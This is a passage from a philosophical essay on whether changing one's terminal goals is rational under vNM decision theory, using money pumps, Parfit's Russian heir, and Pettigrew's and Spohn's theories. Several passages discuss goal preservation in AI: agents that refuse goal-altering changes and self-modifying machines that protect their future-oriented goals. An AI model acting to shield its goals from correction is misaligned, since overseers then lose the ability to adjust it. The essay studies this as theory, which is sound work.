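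In the discussion of *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, the post's author suggests that the axioms presuppose permanence indirectly. They refer to an agent who has preferences, which is hard to make sense of without a mind that persists. But a mind can persist while its preferences change, as the lawyer's does. Preferences need to be stable only so that we can measure them, and this stability isn't part of being rational. If we find someone's utility for Bangkok by offering her one gamble after another, and her tastes shift halfway through, her answers won't be consistent with each other.

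### A money pump across two days

There is another argument that changing goals is irrational. The traveller may satisfy every axiom each day and still lose money because of the change, as someone with cyclical preferences does.

Suppose she starts with a ticket to Bangkok, and a dealer charges a fee of 1 for each swap. On Monday, Amsterdam is worth 5 more to her than Bangkok, so she pays 1 and swaps. On Tuesday, Bangkok is worth 5 more to her than Amsterdam, so she pays another 1 and swaps back. She now has the ticket she started with and has lost 2. If we give the less attractive city a utility of 0 on each day, her options score as follows:

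| What she does | What she ends up with | Scored by u₁ (Monday) | Scored by u₂ (Tuesday) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never swaps | Bangkok, no fees | 0 | 5 |
| Swaps on Monday only | Amsterdam, one fee | 4 | −1 |
| Swaps and swaps back | Bangkok, two fees | −2 | 3 |

In both columns, swapping twice is worse than never swapping, so she had reason to regret her two swaps under both her old preferences and her new ones.

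The loss from a change like this is limited, however. A person with cyclical preferences will keep paying for as long as the dealer keeps making offers, but the traveller has changed her mind once, so the dealer can take her through the cycle of trades only once. To drain her savings, he would need her to change back on Wednesday and again on Thursday.

She also has to be unaware of what is coming. If she knew on Monday what she would want on Tuesday, she would expect a swap to leave her with Bangkok and two fees, a score of −2 under u₁. She would instead keep her ticket, at a score of 0. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends most of the vNM axioms by showing that agents who violate them can be led into a certain loss. He requires that the agent know the whole sequence of offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily irrational.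 The traveller who didn't see her change coming doesn't meet this requirement.

But the dealer can exploit her even if she knows everything in advance. Suppose she has the Amsterdam ticket on Monday and knows that he will offer her a free swap to Bangkok on Tuesday, and that she will accept. By u₁, the swap would reduce her score from 5 to 0, so she would willingly pay him 1 on Monday to withdraw the offer. She then keeps Amsterdam but has paid a fee. Both functions rank this below keeping Amsterdam for free, which she could have done by refusing the swap on Tuesday.

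### What would make the loss irrational

This second scheme resembles Gustafsson's money pumps, except that the traveller's preferences change. Gustafsson states explicitly that his agents do not revise their preferences during the decision problem, so when one pays for something it could have kept for free, he can blame the structure of those preferences. The traveller's preferences have no structural fault on either day.

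The traveller can be compared with a brother and sister who share a ticket. The sister controls it on Monday and wants to go to Amsterdam, while the brother controls it on Tuesday and wants to go to Bangkok. She pays the dealer 1 to keep her brother from swapping it. Together they have wasted money, but neither has incoherent preferences. If the traveller is different, it must be because her preferences on Monday and Tuesday belong to one person. We therefore need a premise about how one person's preferences at different times should be related, and the vNM axioms don't provide one.

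The simplest candidate is a rule that a rational person's preferences must stay the same. The traveller would certainly be irrational under this rule, but adopting it assumes what the money pump was supposed to prove. The rule would also make a child irrational for growing out of wanting to be a pirate.

A weaker premise is that a rational agent avoids any course of action that is worse than some alternative according to every utility function it has along the way. The simplest form of this premise is too strict, because people can lose money in the same way when only their beliefs change. For example, a concert-goer pays £1 to exchange an open-air ticket for an indoor one after a forecast of rain, then pays another £1 to change back when the forecast improves. She ends up with her original ticket and £2 less, but she acted sensibly each time.

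We could restrict the premise to losses that the agent foresees. The traveller who pays to have the offer withdrawn would then violate it. But she could comply either by keeping the same preferences on both days or by letting them change and still refusing the swap on Tuesday, as she might if she had made herself a promise. The brother and sister could save their money through a similar agreement while still wanting different holidays. So the premise forbids waste but allows goals to change.

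Philosophers also disagree about whether rationality applies to a whole sequence of actions. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) compares cyclical preferences with violations of Reflection, a principle that links your present degrees of belief to those you expect to have later. It uses the comparison to question whether being open to exploitation proves that someone is irrational, and suggests that the rationality of actions is local rather than global. On a local view, the traveller acted rationally on both Monday and Tuesday because she had good reason for what she did each day, and there is no further question of whether the two actions were rational together.

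In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that instrumental rationality requires people to follow the core rules of decision theory only if they want their dispositions to choose to be stable across time and across different situations. She starts by observing that someone with cyclical preferences can escape a money pump without giving up those preferences for good. They could act against a preference at the crucial moment or change it temporarily. Only a person who wants to be stable has a reason to avoid these escapes.

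If the traveller has this desire, it affects what she should do on Tuesday. After one swap, u₂ assigns −1 to keeping the Amsterdam ticket and 3 to swapping back. If her dislike of reversing her decisions outweighs this difference of 4, she should keep the Amsterdam ticket. She would then be acting on a goal she has on Tuesday, not on Monday's discarded preference. If she has no such desire, or loses it overnight along with her enthusiasm for Amsterdam, Thoma's argument gives her no reason to be steady.

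The money pump seems to establish at most that unstable goals often lead to losses, and that an agent that dislikes those losses has a reason to limit the instability. A person who gives up a terminal goal once, after thinking about it, may also judge that the change was worth what they lost by making it.

### Outcomes as whole histories

Some people live on a boat in summer and in a flat in winter, and pay a removal firm twice a year. Every autumn they are back where they started, with less money. They want the boat in summer and the flat in winter, and they get both, so nobody thinks the removal firm is exploiting them.

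The traveller might be like this if she likes having a ticket to Amsterdam on Monday and one to Bangkok on Tuesday, and thinks the variety is worth two fees. In that case, "Bangkok, two fees" leaves out something she cares about, and the table was wrong to treat it as a worse version of "Bangkok, no fees". *A confusion about preference orderings* applies this reasoning to an agent that cycles through A, B and C forever. Under orthodox decision theory, the agent is rational even if it pays for every circuit, as long as it likes the resulting history of the world. Money pump arguments seem to assume that agents care about the state they are in at a particular time.

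Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, finds a related weakness in these arguments. They need the same outcome to appear at several points in a decision tree, so that we can say the agent has paid to return to it. But an outcome has to specify everything the agent cares about, and if that includes the choices that led to it, no outcome can appear twice.

Schwarz suggests testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about accumulating money. For that agent, ending up with less money is a loss however it came about, and a rule is bad if it leads the agent into a loss it could have avoided. He hopes to extend this verdict to agents with other desires, because the correct rule should be the same for everyone. This may help defend expected utility maximisation, but it can't show that goals should stay the same, because the test stipulates an agent whose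 goal never changes.

Once utility depends on whole histories, we can find a fixed utility function for any behaviour at all. Everitt and colleagues give a simple recipe, in the model they used to study self-modification. Take any policy π, which picks an action after every possible history. Then define a utility function that looks only at the most recent action:

u^π(history) = 1 if the latest action is the one π would pick, and 0 otherwise

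No utility function in their model can return more than 1 at any step. An agent that always follows π gets 1 every time, so it gets the highest possible total, and π is optimal for u^π. (They make this claim for agents that can't modify themselves.)

We can apply the recipe to the traveller. Her policy is to swap on Monday, then on Tuesday to swap back if she has the Amsterdam ticket and keep her ticket if it is the Bangkok one. Ignoring any discount for later utility, swapping twice scores 2. Never swapping scores 1, because she departs from the policy on Monday but follows it on Tuesday. Swapping only on Monday also scores 1. This function therefore ranks swapping twice highest, although both u₁ and u₂ rank it below never swapping.

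The recipe also works for the lawyer. Suppose she pursues the partnership until she is forty and then gives it up. We can write a function that assigns one point for every day she pursues it before her fortieth birthday and every day she doesn't pursue it afterwards. According to this function, she had the same peculiar terminal goal all her life and achieved it.

She could object that, at thirty, she would have ranked a life in which she made partner at forty-five above one in which she lost interest at forty, and the function ranks them the other way round. If preferences are judgements, her objection is decisive, because a utility function has to fit all her preferences between lotteries, not only her actions. But if preferences are only dispositions to choose, no choice she makes or would have made counts against the function. At thirty, she might have signed a contract that fined her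 if she ever gave up, but the function can assign a point to signing it too, since a policy covers every situation she could be in.

### The charge of vacuity

Philosophers had already made a similar complaint about the idea that rational people maximise utility. Adrian Piper's *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* describes Sylvester, who would like to be a dentist, a poet and a rich man. He decides that being a rich dentist would make him happiest, but then finds himself writing poems, attending readings and publishing a little magazine while his dental practice suffers. He regrets the money and cruises he will miss.

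If we may always reorder someone's priorities to match what he does, then whatever he does will satisfy them, and the requirement to be coherent is empty. This is a problem for a defender of the model who says that Sylvester's priorities have changed and that poetry now comes first. The defender might instead deny that writing poetry is a genuine action of Sylvester's, since it doesn't serve his ends, but Piper finds this absurd because writing poems and publishing a magazine are clearly actions.

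Sylvester's case shows that if every pattern of behaviour counts as coherent, we can't distinguish a man who has stopped wanting to be a dentist from one who still wants to be a dentist but keeps neglecting his patients. The first has changed his goals, while the second is failing to pursue the goals he has. If they behave the same way, a utility function fitted to their behaviour will be the same for both.

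Researchers have made the same point about machines. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this to argue that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because all behaviour maximises some function but not all behaviour is directed at a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that his argument is technically sound, but says it misses an important connection between maximising a utility function and being goal-directed.

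The theorem is therefore of little help in judging whether a change of goals is rational, however we describe outcomes. If we describe them narrowly, as tickets and fees, the traveller has different utility functions on Monday and Tuesday, and the axioms don't bear on whether that is rational. If we describe them as whole histories, a single utility function can fit whatever she does on both days, so the axioms rule nothing out.

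We might look for a description in between, such as one where the day on which someone has a ticket makes no difference to the value of having it. The traveller would then be worse off after two swaps, as most people would expect. But if we applied the same rule to homes, we would have to criticise the people who move between a boat and a flat. To avoid that, we would have to explain why it is reasonable to care about the season but not the day of the week. The explanation might be good, but it would be a claim about what is worth caring about, and the vNM axioms contain no such claims.

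### The case for calling the puzzle inconsequential

These results support a deflationary view of the puzzle. The theorem's utility function only summarizes the agent's preferences, so when the lawyer's preferences change, a new function replaces the old one. Similarly, a new road makes a town's maps out of date, but the old maps were never a reason not to build it. It is equally misguided to ask how an agent could justify a change of goals by its old utility function.

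The argument for goal preservation doesn't undermine this view. To refuse the pill, Gandhi only needs to rank a future with more murders below one with fewer. His reasoning doesn't depend on lotteries or on the continuity or independence axioms. An agent with different preferences might welcome the pill and still satisfy all four axioms. The deflationist can therefore accept all of Omohundro's and Bostrom's observations about agents that care about the future, but deny that they follow from vNM rationality.

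The lawyer doesn't violate any axiom before, during or after the change in her goals. If asked whether the change was rational, the deflationist can answer that the vNM theorem doesn't address that question.

The axioms place no condition on a goal change that simply happens to an agent, but expected utility theory does apply when the agent can choose whether its goals will change. Suppose that on Monday an agent can take or refuse a pill that would change its goals. Each option has its own lottery over what happens next, and by completeness the agent must rank them. If it prefers to refuse and takes the pill anyway, it has acted against its own preferences. Under the theory, the agent should choose whichever option it prefers on Monday, which need not be the one that preserves its current goals.

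### Why the narrowness still matters

People use the theorem to predict what agents will do and to explain what it is to be rational, as well as to represent preferences at a single time. Whether goals persist matters a great deal for the first two uses, but not for the third.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines an argument for expecting advanced AI systems to behave as if they maximised expected utility. Its two main premises are that agents who violate the axioms are open to exploitation and that highly capable systems will avoid being exploited. Bales rejects the first premise because nobody has shown that violating the continuity axiom makes an agent exploitable. Someone who violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of a bad outcome and still pay a penny when the risk is 0.01% or smaller, which may be odd but doesn't guarantee a loss.

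He also considers a third premise, that knowing a system behaves like an expected-utility maximiser would help us predict its actions. Without this, he says, the model would have little point. The premise runs into difficulty when goals can change. Suppose we watch a machine turn all its wire into paperclips on Monday. One utility function that fits this behaviour counts paperclips on every day of the week. Another counts paperclips on Monday and staples from Tuesday onwards. The machine is a perfect expected-utility maximiser under either function, so to predict what it will make tomorrow, we need to know which one it has.

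Most people would bet on paperclips, perhaps because the first function is simpler or because they know who built the machine and why. These are good reasons, but they don't come from the theorem. Designers face the same problem, since a proof that their system has coherent preferences today doesn't show what its preferences will be next year.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah's view that coherence arguments give us no reason to expect goal-directed machines. The force she describes might also make goals more stable. In the discussion of *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Steven Byrnes suggests that the issue becomes clearer if we talk about caring what happens in the future instead of acting like a VNM-agent. An agent with strong preferences about the future has an incentive to protect them, for the same reasons as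 Gandhi. Another participant worries that self-modifying machines could come to care more and more about the future, because agents that care about future results also want to preserve their tendency to pursue them. If that is right, we should often expect stable goals in practice, but because of what the agents care about and how they develop, not because of the axioms.

People also treat expected utility theory as a complete ideal of rationality. Kim says many decision theorists hold that someone is instrumentally rational if and only if their preferences in each decision are coherent. He quotes Maurice Allais, who devised the best-known counterexample to independence, as holding that "Ends are completely arbitrary" apart from the need for consistency. If coherence is the only test of someone's ends, and it applies only to their preferences at one time, then no change from one coherent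 set of ends to another is more rational than any other. Someone who accepts this view therefore can't treat the theorem's lack of implications about goal change as a harmless limit on its scope.

*Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* suggests that people, and perhaps AI language models, sometimes act like expected-utility maximisers because they have taken them as role models, and that believing in this ideal makes them better at approximating it. The essay also considers whether there are other stable ways to be a mind, and tentatively offers an economy as an example. An economy has no fixed utility function, because people with different goals keep gaining and losing money and influence, yet over time it becomes better at getting things done. It also violates independence. Someone who cares about an event may spend heavily to prepare for it and so have less influence if it doesn't happen.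 What the economy would pursue without the event therefore depends on how likely the event seemed. The essay acknowledges that it can't explain how an economy would protect itself from thieves or invaders, but it can't explain how an expected-utility maximiser would keep its own goals intact either.

The lawyer's case shows why the ideal is incomplete. Suppose she had lost her ambition after a blow to the head instead of after months of thinking about her life. She might have ended up with the same coherent preferences. The vNM theorem gives us no way to distinguish the two changes, although most people would say that she had reasons for only one of them. The deflationist can reply that some other theory should explain the difference, but then the deflationist accepts that the question is real and that expected utility theory alone cannot answer it.

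## Choosing when one expects one's goals to change

The lawyer did not expect her change of heart, but other people can predict that they will want something different in ten years. They have not chosen the change and may even dread it, but they have to make decisions now that will affect them then.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagined a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse consent if he ever asks for it, which he does in middle age.

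Parfit asked whether the wife is still bound by her promise. Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the other person from it. A smoker who asks you never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one may be an exception, but Parfit thought such exceptions arise because something like addiction clouds the person's judgement. The middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit suggested that his wife might still refuse him, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and her husband is now only a "later self" of that man. On Parfit's view, what matters in a person's survival is how strongly memories, intentions and character connect one part of a life with another. We can divide a person's life into successive selves, much as we divide the history of England into periods.

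The young man has an earlier problem, which is whether to sign at all.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Suppose he is certain to lose his ideals, and his wife is certain to keep her promise. If he signs, the document will give the land away. If he doesn't, he will decide what to do with the land when he inherits it. Signing has a small cost in legal fees and family quarrels. The utilities below are invented:

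| What happens | Scored by the young man | Scored by the older man |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't sign, and later gives the land away | 10 | 1 |
| He signs, and the document gives the land away | 9 | 0 |
| He doesn't sign, and later keeps the land | 0 | 10 |

A *naive* agent picks the whole course of action that his present utility function ranks highest, and assumes he will carry it out. The naive Russian chooses the first row. He saves the legal fees and plans to give the land away himself. By the time he inherits it, he has the older man's utilities and keeps it, so he ends up in the third row, which the young man ranks last. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agents make the same mistake when they assume they will stick to their present policy even if their goals change.

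A *sophisticated* agent works backward from his last choice. He predicts what he will do at each later point, using the utilities he will have then, and discards every plan he would not carry out. He then uses his present utilities to choose among the remaining plans. The Russian predicts that he would keep any land he was free to keep, so he discards the plan in the first row. Of the other two, he prefers the one with utility 9 to the one with utility 0, so he signs.

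The economist Robert Strotz described this method, which he called "consistent planning", in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955–56), and Peter Hammond developed it in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn points out in *Strategic Rationality* (1999) that precommitment, which Strotz treated as a separate strategy, is a special case of consistent planning in which the agent makes himself unable to break the plan later.

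The method also works when the change is uncertain. If the Russian has a probability p of losing his ideals, not signing is worth 10(1 − p) to him, because he will give the land away freely if he remains a socialist. Signing is worth 9 either way. So he should sign if the chance of losing his ideals is more than 10%.

A *resolute* agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and follows it, even if he would otherwise choose differently when the time came. The resolute Russian doesn't sign, inherits the land and gives it away. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

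Strotz was thinking mainly of impatience. Suppose someone values a reward by dividing it by one plus the number of days she must wait. She prefers £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, since 110/32 is greater than 100/31. Thirty days later, her preference has reversed, since £100 at once is worth 100 to her and £110 the next day is worth only 55. If she had instead multiplied each reward by 0.95 for every day of waiting, she would have preferred the £110 throughout. Strotz showed that only this kind of discounting, called exponential, never leads to such reversals. Spohn counts the reversal as a change in her utility function, because she now gives the stages of her life different relative importance.

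### Why the older man should keep to the plan

In the Russian's case, both the young man and the older man prefer giving the land away freely to giving it away through the document, by 10 to 9 and by 1 to 0 respectively. A resolute agent gives it away freely, but a sophisticated one uses the document. McClennen objected that sophisticated choice can lead people to results like this, which are worse than some alternative by every standard they will ever have.

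But on the day he inherits, the older man can have 10 by keeping the land or 1 by giving it away, and he no longer shares the ideals behind the plan. He is much like the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle who has already received the million dollars. He might reason, as Gauthier's farmer did, that he is better off than if he had been the sort of person who breaks such plans, because the young man would then have signed and left him with 0. That is true, but he can still keep the land because the document is unsigned.

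Spohn reports the common criticism that resolute choice asks people to carry out a plan by a sheer act of will, and offers two ways around it. One is to treat the whole plan as one long action, which removes the later decision, though he calls this a formal trick. The other is that the agent's utilities might change when he realizes he is in a trap, so that he wants what the plan requires. Spohn admits that critics will find this at least as miraculous as resolute choice. Such a change is especially hard to believe in the Russian's case. If he could restore his ideals in middle age by noticing that he would otherwise have wasted a legal fee, he would have had little reason to worry about losing them.

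### When the later preferences should count

A sophisticated agent uses his later utilities to predict what he will do, but not to judge whether it would be good. This seems right for the Russian, who regards his future self as a kind of traitor. In more ordinary cases it would be absurd. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines that on Monday you offer to bring him ice cream on Friday. He enjoys lemon sorbet more at the start of the week and dark chocolate more at the end. Clearly he should ask for the chocolate, although he would rather eat lemon today. He also remembers telling his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother replied that he didn't want to like broccoli, because then he would eat it, and he hated it.

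The joke works because the brother's terminal goal stays the same. He wants to enjoy his food, and only which food he enjoys will change. One could try to describe every change of values this way, by saying that a person's goal is always to have whatever they want at the time. On this view, the best life is the one in which each moment goes best by the standards of that moment.

Pettigrew gives two objections. The first concerns a writer, Chinara, who longs to have written a novel. She doesn't value the process of writing, and she knows that once the book is finished she will stop caring about having written one. She will never have what she wants while she still wants it, yet she would hardly be irrational to write the novel.

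His other objection is that the view makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Aneri can become a conservation officer, which suits her present values fairly well, or a police officer, which doesn't. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity much more. Suppose she gives conservation work a utility of 5 now and would continue to do so. She gives police work 3 now but would give it 10 once she was doing it. The police career is then better if each career is judged by the values she would have while pursuing it. But someone who would adopt any values that the world satisfied well enough hardly seems to have valued anything.

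Krister Bykvist defended a related answer in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), which Pettigrew describes as the closest forerunner of his own work. In Bykvist's main example, you are thinking of getting married, and you know that if you do, you will wish you were single, and if you don't, you will wish you were married. You would regret either choice, so asking which one you would regret doesn't help. Bykvist argues that prudence depends on how you would feel about each life while leading it, not on how you would feel about the life you didn't lead. Suppose that if you married, you would rate your married life 4 and the single life you gave up 6, and that if you stayed single, you would rate your single life 2 and the marriage you gave up 5. On this view you should marry, because 4 is more than 2.

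This rule is attractive when the question is which life would be better *for you*, which was Bykvist's subject, but less so as a general rule of rational choice. Under this rule, Aneri should join the police because 10 is more than 5, whatever she now thinks of police work. The young Russian would also object that he wants the peasants to have the land, not to arrange a life that he will like.

### Transformative experience

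So far we have assumed that people know how they will value things after the change. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that they often can't know this. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Pettigrew describes an experience as personally transformative if it changes our values. An experience is epistemically transformative if you can't know what it is like until you have had it. Having a first child may be transformative in both ways.

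M-Phi's *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) describes expected utility theory as requiring a utility for every possible outcome. A childless woman may have good evidence about her chances of having a healthy child. But if the value of being a parent depends on what it is like, and she can't know that, she can't assign a utility to becoming one.

One reply is to treat her future utilities as another uncertainty. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance she would come to give parenthood a utility of 9 and a 40% chance she would give it 2. Its expected utility by her future standards is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, which she can compare with, say, 5 for remaining childless. To do this she needs evidence about how parenthood affects people like her, but she doesn't have to imagine how it would feel.

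Paul objects that someone who makes such a personal decision from statistics about other people is not choosing authentically, because they give too little weight to their own point of view. Paul suggests asking instead whether we want to discover who we would become. This may be good advice about choosing a life, but it doesn't show that the calculation is impossible. The Russian might not be able to imagine what it is like to love an estate, but he could still have seen enough young socialists grow comfortable to know what he will probably do with his own estate.

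### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Even if the woman knew exactly what she would come to want, she would still have to decide how much it should count. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, proposes that in such decisions he should treat himself as a collective of different selves with different values. In his book he turns this into a formula. Let U₁ to Uₙ be a person's utility functions at different times, past, present and future, in a given state of the world s. Give each a weight α between 0 and 1, such that the weights add up to 1. The utility that the person should use for the decision is

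U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

The person then chooses the action that maximizes the expected value of this sum, given their current degrees of belief. Each state must specify both what happens in the outside world and how the person's values change, so the formula covers uncertainty about future preferences.

Only the utilities need weights. Pettigrew thinks that a rational person's present beliefs already take account of what they know about their beliefs at other times, because beliefs at every time are meant to be accurate. Similarly, if I decide on behalf of a group, its members can complain if I use only my own wishes, but not if I use my own best estimate of the facts.

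We can apply the formula to the Russian, giving no weight to his childhood and assuming that he will keep the land if he doesn't sign:

| Weight on young man | Weight on older man | Value of signing | Value of not signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 0 = 6.3 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 0 = 3.6 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

He should sign under the first set of weights but not the second. The verdict changes when the weight on the young man is 10/19, or about 0.53. For Aneri, the threshold is 5/7, and she should join the police only if the weight on her present self is lower.

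Pettigrew also argues that past selves can deserve some weight. Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with friends to practise and to study for a second career that would support her music. Then she lost interest in music and came to care about physics. She owes her university place partly to those earlier sacrifices, so Pettigrew thinks it reasonable, though not always required, for her to consider the musical career they were meant to serve. He compares her to a young woman who takes account of her late grandmother's wish that she go to university, because her grandmother gave up a great deal for her education.

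If the older Russian thought like this, he would have a reason to be resolute. Suppose he inherits the land without having signed anything, and gives his younger self's goals a weight of β and his current goals a weight of 1 − β. Giving the land away is worth 10β + 1(1 − β), and keeping it is worth 10(1 − β), so he should give it away if β is more than 9/19, or about 0.47. If the young man could count on his older self to give his goals that much weight, he wouldn't need the document.

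### A common scale

Unlike sophisticated choice, Pettigrew's formula adds the young man's utilities to the older man's, so a weight such as 0.6 has no meaning until we put both sets of utilities on a common scale, which the vNM theorem doesn't provide. If we divide all the older man's utilities by five, not signing is worth 1.2 instead of 6 with the second set of weights, and the Russian should sign after all.

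We might fix it by finding something that the change does not affect. Suppose the Russian will care about his mother's health just as much in middle age as he does now. We could take the difference between her being well and her being ill as the unit for both functions, and then ask how much of it he would trade for the land at each age. But we would need grounds for saying that he cares just as much, and his preferences at each time show only how he ranks her health against other things at that time. Memory, feelings and behaviour may provide some evidence. Such comparisons are probably easier within one life than between two strangers, although Pettigrew acknowledges that some philosophers think both are impossible.

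A weighted sum also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Pettigrew illustrates this with two people, Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home. Both assign staying at home a utility of 0. Maura assigns 3 to seeing a film about the president and −5 to seeing a political drama set in the city, while Noni's utilities are the reverse. Each is 75% confident that it is the film she would like, so each expects a utility of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going. If we average those expectations, they should go. But if we first average their utilities for each kind of film, both kinds get −1, and they should stay at home. The same can happen between the selves of one person when their beliefs differ. Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes finely enough to include everything that any of the selves cares about, and to average the utilities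 of those outcomes, which means that Maura and Noni should stay at home.

### Where the weights come from

Burri (2022) observes in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that the theory's only rational constraint on the weights is that they add up to one. Both rows of the Russian's second table are therefore rational, and the formula doesn't determine which he should use.

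Following Parfit, Pettigrew thinks we may reasonably give more weight to selves with whom we share more memories, beliefs and, above all, values. This prevents a fanatical future self from determining the choice. Suppose the older Russian will be so greedy that keeping the land has a utility of 30 for him. With fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, not signing would be worth 9 and signing only 6.3, so the young man would have to keep the land because his older self would be so greedy. But if the older man's weight falls as his values become more distant, say to 0.15, not signing is worth 4.5 and signing 7.65, so signing is better.

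The same advice also favours present values that are morally worse than later ones. One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can join a pension scheme that will irrevocably give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but expects that when he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should join. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and expects to prefer charity later. If nearby values count for more, she should bind herself to buy portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable for her to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. The theory allows this, but the weights then come from a moral judgement and not from the theory. Burri adds that she doesn't think decision theory can do much better.

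A deeper objection is that the weights may reflect only the present self's preferences. If the young man wants to respect what he will later value, that is one of his present preferences, and his present utility function should already include it. Pettigrew accepts that this would be correct if utilities only summarized preferences, as they do under the vNM theorem. But he thinks people form preferences by consulting their values, so he can distinguish the values a person has at each time from the "decision-making" utilities that combine them.

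This distinction makes the proposal coherent, but the present self still sets the weights when the decision is made, and the future self has no say in them. A young socialist who despises landowners may give his future self a weight of zero, and the formula then depends only on his current utility function.

### Spohn's ranking of future points of view

Spohn thinks an agent should rank their different points of view rather than weigh them against one another in this way. A future decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires someone will have when they next choose, can be superior to the present one, inferior to it, or neither. It is superior if the person has learned more by then, and inferior if they have been brainwashed.

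His main example is a dinner party in the country. He can drive there or take a cab, and he knows he will be drunk by the end of the evening. Taking cabs both ways has a utility of −40. If he drives there, he will choose how to get home while drunk, and he will then assign a utility of −5 to driving and −30 to a cab. When sober, he assigns −50 to driving home drunk because of the danger. He correctly predicts that he would drive home if he had his car. He should judge that drive by his sober standards, compare −50 with −40, and order the cab. If he used his drunken evaluation instead, he would compare −5 with −40 and take the car.

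Under the general rule, the agent predicts his later actions from the utilities he will actually have, as a sophisticated agent does. He then evaluates those actions from the best point of view he could have reached, the one he would have if all the favourable changes took place and none of the unfavourable ones did. For example, if middle age would teach the Russian a great deal about farming but also make him selfish, he should judge his options with his older self's knowledge and his younger self's generosity.

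If he regards the loss of his ideals as a change for the worse, he should use the young man's utilities, which are 9 for signing and 0 for not signing. If he regards it as growing up, he should use the older man's, which are 0 for signing and 10 for not signing. Spohn's rule also tells him to use the older man's utilities when neither point of view is superior and he can't prevent the change. This is sensible for tastes that change with age, such as a liking for beer, but surprising for ideals. A tolerant socialist, who thinks that landowners' values are no worse than his own, would have to leave the land to his older self, however much he now wants the peasants to have it.

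Unlike Pettigrew, Spohn allows no trade-off between a superior and an inferior point of view. If there were a trade-off, he asks, why shouldn't a person choose to be a lucky idiot rather than an intellectual who is always in doubt? If better points of view only received numerical bonuses, a happy enough idiot would still come out ahead. A strict ranking prevents this, and it also prevents the older Russian from prevailing by being greedier. The disadvantage is that a point of view only slightly worse than the present one gets no weight. Spohn's rule also needs a common scale when an agent compares options that he would evaluate from different points of view, and Spohn acknowledges that he assumes one without defending it.

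The present self also influences the ranking. Spohn describes the ranking as the agent's subjective assessment and leaves open whether it is correct. A young heir who despises the peasants, and fears that age will make him pity them, can rank pity as inferior and sign a document that keeps the peasants off the land forever. Spohn does mention that people use some rough standards, tending to trust changes that come from education or that they brought about themselves, and to distrust changes produced by advertisers or drugs.

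By these standards, much depends on why the Russian's ideals will fade. The young man has some reason to defer to the older man if the older man keeps the land because he has seen peasants on a neighbouring estate lose theirs to moneylenders within a year, but not if he keeps it because he has grown used to living comfortably.

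## Treating a change of goals as learning

The young Russian has some reason to defer to his older self if the older man has learned something. This suggests another answer to the puzzle about changing goals. Perhaps an agent never has to replace its utility function, but can be uncertain which one is right and revise its view when it gets new evidence. Decision theory already has a rule for revising beliefs, so a change of goals that is really a change of belief wouldn't need a separate rule.

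This approach is called value learning. The agent keeps one standard fixed and lets its beliefs do all the changing.

### Two utility functions and some evidence

Suppose the lawyer can stay at her firm and become a partner (option x) or leave to work for a tenants' charity (option y). She isn't sure what makes a career worth having. It is distinction in one's profession according to function A, and being useful to people according to function B. She gives A a credence of 0.6 and B 0.4.

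| | Stay (x) | Leave (y) | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function A | 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| Function B | 0 | 12 | 0.4 | 2/3 |

At first, staying is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and leaving is worth 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, so she stays. The firm then lends her to the charity for a month, and she finds the work absorbing even though nobody important notices it. She thinks this experience was three times as likely if B is right as if A is right. The odds of A to B change from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.6 to 1.2, so her credences are now 1/3 in A and 2/3 in B. Leaving is now worth 2/3 × 12 = 8 and staying is worth 1/3 × 10 ≈ 3.3, so she resigns.

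If we describe the outcomes fully, her terminal goals haven't changed by the vNM theorem's test, though to her colleagues she seems to have given one up. A full description includes which function is right as well as which job she has, so there are four outcomes. Staying has utility 10 if A is right and 0 if B is, while leaving has utility 0 if A is right and 12 if B is. These utilities are the same before and after her month at the charity. Schwarz makes a similar division in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, where an agent's overall utilities depend on its credences and an "intrinsic utility function" for the things it ultimately cares about.

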